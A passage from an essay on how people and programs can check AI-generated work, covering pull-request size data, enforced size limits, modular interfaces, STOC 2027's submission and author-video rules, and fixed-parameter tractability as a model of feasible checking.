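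The size of a change is the easiest of the six to measure. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, the median change was 93 lines of Java with agents and 52 without. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found almost no difference, with medians of 90 and 88 lines. The mix of tools may explain the disagreement. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that merged changes by Claude and Devin tended to be larger than people's, while Copilot's tended to be smaller.

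Larger changes also tend to have more problems. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged AI-written pull requests tended to be larger than merged ones. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger pull requests were more likely to conflict with other changes to the same code. But even a small change, such as altering one number, can break a distant part of a program.

### Typical sizes and enforced limits

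Even if a parameter is usually small, checking can become infeasible in the cases where it is large. In *PR4Code*, a few pull requests changed hundreds of files. A generator may produce such an output by accident, or on purpose if it is hostile.

A checker can instead enforce a limit K by measuring k first and rejecting every output with k > K, however good it may be. If checking takes f(k)·n^c steps, checking any accepted output takes at most f(K)·n^c, even if the generator chooses the slowest one to check that it can find. The checker must measure k without trusting the generator, although the generator can help by supplying a certificate such as a tree decomposition. A ban on goto works similarly.

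The total amount of work to check can grow even when each output stays small. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) followed two projects that develop software for running language models. The median merged pull request stayed at two files and about 20 added lines, while the number of pull requests rose about 20-fold. If each took the same time to review, total review time would also have risen about 20-fold.

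DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The maintainers now limit each contributor without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. This makes contributors choose what matters most to them, but the total number of open pull requests also depends on the number of contributors. The monthly number of first-time contributors more than tripled between June and October, and Lamb reports that the total is still climbing.

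### A 2,000-line change, whole or in 20 modules

Suppose an AI system submits a 2,000-line change all at once, and any two lines might be incompatible. A reviewer then has 1,999,000 pairs of lines to consider.

Suppose the system divides the same work into 20 modules of 100 lines. Each module includes a five-line interface, and modules can affect one another only through these interfaces. There are 4,950 pairs of lines within each module, or 99,000 in total, and the 100 interface lines add at most 4,950 more. The checker has about 104,000 pairs to consider, 19 times fewer than without the modules. For errors that involve three lines, the combinations fall from 1.3 billion to 3.4 million, or about 390 times fewer.

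The interfaces have to be short. If each had 50 lines instead of five, there would be up to 600,000 pairs, and the saving would shrink from a factor of 19 to about three. The checker can reject any module or interface that is too long, and a compiler can block direct access to a module's private parts. But modules can also interact through a shared file or database, so the checker has to forbid such connections or count them as part of the interface.

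Narrow interfaces also make assume-guarantee reasoning easier. If each of 20 modules has ten states and the rest of the system can affect it in only four ways, checking the modules one at a time covers 20 × 10 × 4 = 800 combinations instead of 10^20 joint states.

Submitting every module separately may not help human reviewers. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests with more than one file. Each additional file lowered the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, going from 10 files to 20 lowers the odds by about 60 percent.

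But when a pull request contained around ten files, those files were the least likely to be involved in later bug fixes. Files in very large pull requests did worse, and so did files in very small ones, possibly because reviewers had too little context. These correlations don't prove that ten is the best number, but they suggest that reviewers should see all 20 interfaces together, even if they then review the modules in smaller groups.

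### What a limit costs

Some correct work cannot be put in a form that meets a given limit. For example, the shortest run that demonstrates a real failure may have 10^20 steps, so a checker who accepts only short runs would never see proof of it. A debate with a limit on sensitivity would also exclude long arguments in which every step has to hold.

Small pieces can also be worse than one large piece. Several people sent DataFusion separate patches for special cases of subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). Each patch introduced bugs that produced wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting such patches and started work on a general design.

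However, much AI output is larger than it needs to be, and a limit that removes only the excess does little harm. One DataFusion change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 during review. Another fell from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb asked the author to read the code comments and explain them in their own words. Aryal measured how much shorter proofs could become by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 percent of the possible saving, compared with 73 percent for Mathlib's. But people usually don't know how small a correct version can be, so it's hard to tell when a limit starts to exclude good work.

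Training a model to write checkable answers can make it less accurate. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites work on this by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. In 2024 they trained a language model to solve school-level maths problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, people found its solutions harder to check. When they also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could verify, people checked them more accurately, but the model solved fewer problems than when it was trained for correctness alone. People now give AI systems far harder work, so we can't tell from this experiment how much accuracy would be lost today.

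### STOC 2027 and the author's video

Human checking has become a bottleneck in theoretical computer science too. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions each for 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools now let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers feared receiving too many papers to discuss properly and having speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

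For 2027, STOC limited each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Its *Call for Papers* also requires all authors to be human. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video with the speaker visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. They can't use the video to correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

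The organisers considered 1,200 to 1,600 submissions a reasonable forecast, and STOC's public list has 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take about 690 hours to watch, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is feasible, and the viewing time barely depends on the paper's length. But a video mainly tests whether the author understands the paper. An author can clearly explain a proof that contains a mistake, so reviewers still have to check the paper itself.

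The video also takes the author's own time. Lamb observes that opening a pull request used to take substantial effort, which was evidence of commitment to the project. AI has removed much of that effort, and the video restores some of it for conference papers.

STOC also lets reviewers use language models, but this may not remove the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for code review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests.

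### The tractable cognition thesis

The idea that fixed-parameter tractability (FPT) describes the limits of human thought comes from van Rooij's *Tractable Cognition* (2003). Cognitive psychologists often describe a mental ability as a function, for example from what a person sees to what they recognise. Since brains have limited time and space, the tractable cognition thesis holds that only tractably computable functions can describe the mind. The dominant version of the thesis takes "tractably" to mean in polynomial time. Van Rooij proposed FPT instead, with parameters that are small in practice.

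Suppose someone has 1,000 beliefs, some pairs of which contradict each other, and wants to make them consistent by giving up as few as possible. This is Vertex Cover, so the polynomial-time version implies that people can't do it in general unless P = NP. The FPT version allows that people can do it when they need to give up only a few beliefs. If giving up five is enough, the search tree has at most 32 branches.

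*Tractability and the computational mind*, a review of evidence on categorisation, language and social reasoning, describes several cases in which the polynomial-time version fails but the FPT version succeeds. It also notes that complexity theory defines tractability by what happens as inputs grow without limit. This leads to the common objection that people only deal with inputs of limited size, so a theory about growth may not apply to them.

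Critics also object that people use shortcuts instead of solving problems exactly. Defenders can reply that a shortcut also computes some function, which must itself be tractable. Approximation doesn't guarantee tractability, because many NP-hard problems are also NP-hard to approximate.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers are free to choose the parameter. Every decidable problem is FPT when k is its input length, so the thesis excludes almost nothing until researchers name a parameter and show that it is small in everyday life. They have to do this separately for each mental ability.

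The thesis also gives only a necessary condition. A person checking AI work needs f(k) itself to be small, but the definition of FPT does not require this.

### Polynomial time or FPT as a model of checking

If one polynomial-time check passes its result to another, the combined check still takes polynomial time. The same is true of FPT checks only if the parameter stays bounded. Suppose 20 outputs each require a search with k = 5. Checking them separately takes 20 × 2^5 = 640 branches. If someone combines them into one problem with k = 100 and the checker doesn't separate them, the search can have 2^100 branches, or about 10^30.

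A polynomial time bound also requires no choice of parameter, so nobody can make a hard problem look easy by choosing a convenient one. It covers every input of a given length, including the difficult ones that a hostile generator might produce.

However, polynomial time is a poor guide to which checks are feasible in practice. Inferring types in ML programs, verifying neural networks and confirming that a graph has no 3-colouring are all hard in general. Programs can still infer types when the definitions are not deeply nested, verify a network when few units are undecided, and rule out a 3-colouring when the graph is tree-like. FPT explains these successes. It also distinguishes 2^k·n steps from n^k steps, which both count as polynomial when k is fixed.

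An enforced limit on k combines the advantages of the two models. If the checker rejects every output with k > 10, a check that takes 2^k·n steps never needs more than 1,024·n steps, which is a polynomial bound for every input. FPT is still useful for choosing the limit. For the 2,000-line change, raising the limit from 10 to 11 would double the work of this check but multiply the work of an n^k check by 2,000.

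Human readers need a stricter standard than either model provides, because even one step per line can take them too long. At a line a minute, reading Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take more than a century of full-time work. The amount of human work in a check should therefore depend only on k, and machines should do all the work that grows with n.

With a kernel, a program shrinks the problem, and a person could check what is left if it is small enough. Similarly, in *PaperFormalizer*, Lean checks the 26,000 lines and the author confirms the assumptions. FPT is therefore a better model than polynomial time for checks that people and machines share, as long as a program can measure k and enforce a limit on it. But nobody has named such a parameter for deciding whether a change solves the right problem, so FPT has no advantage there.
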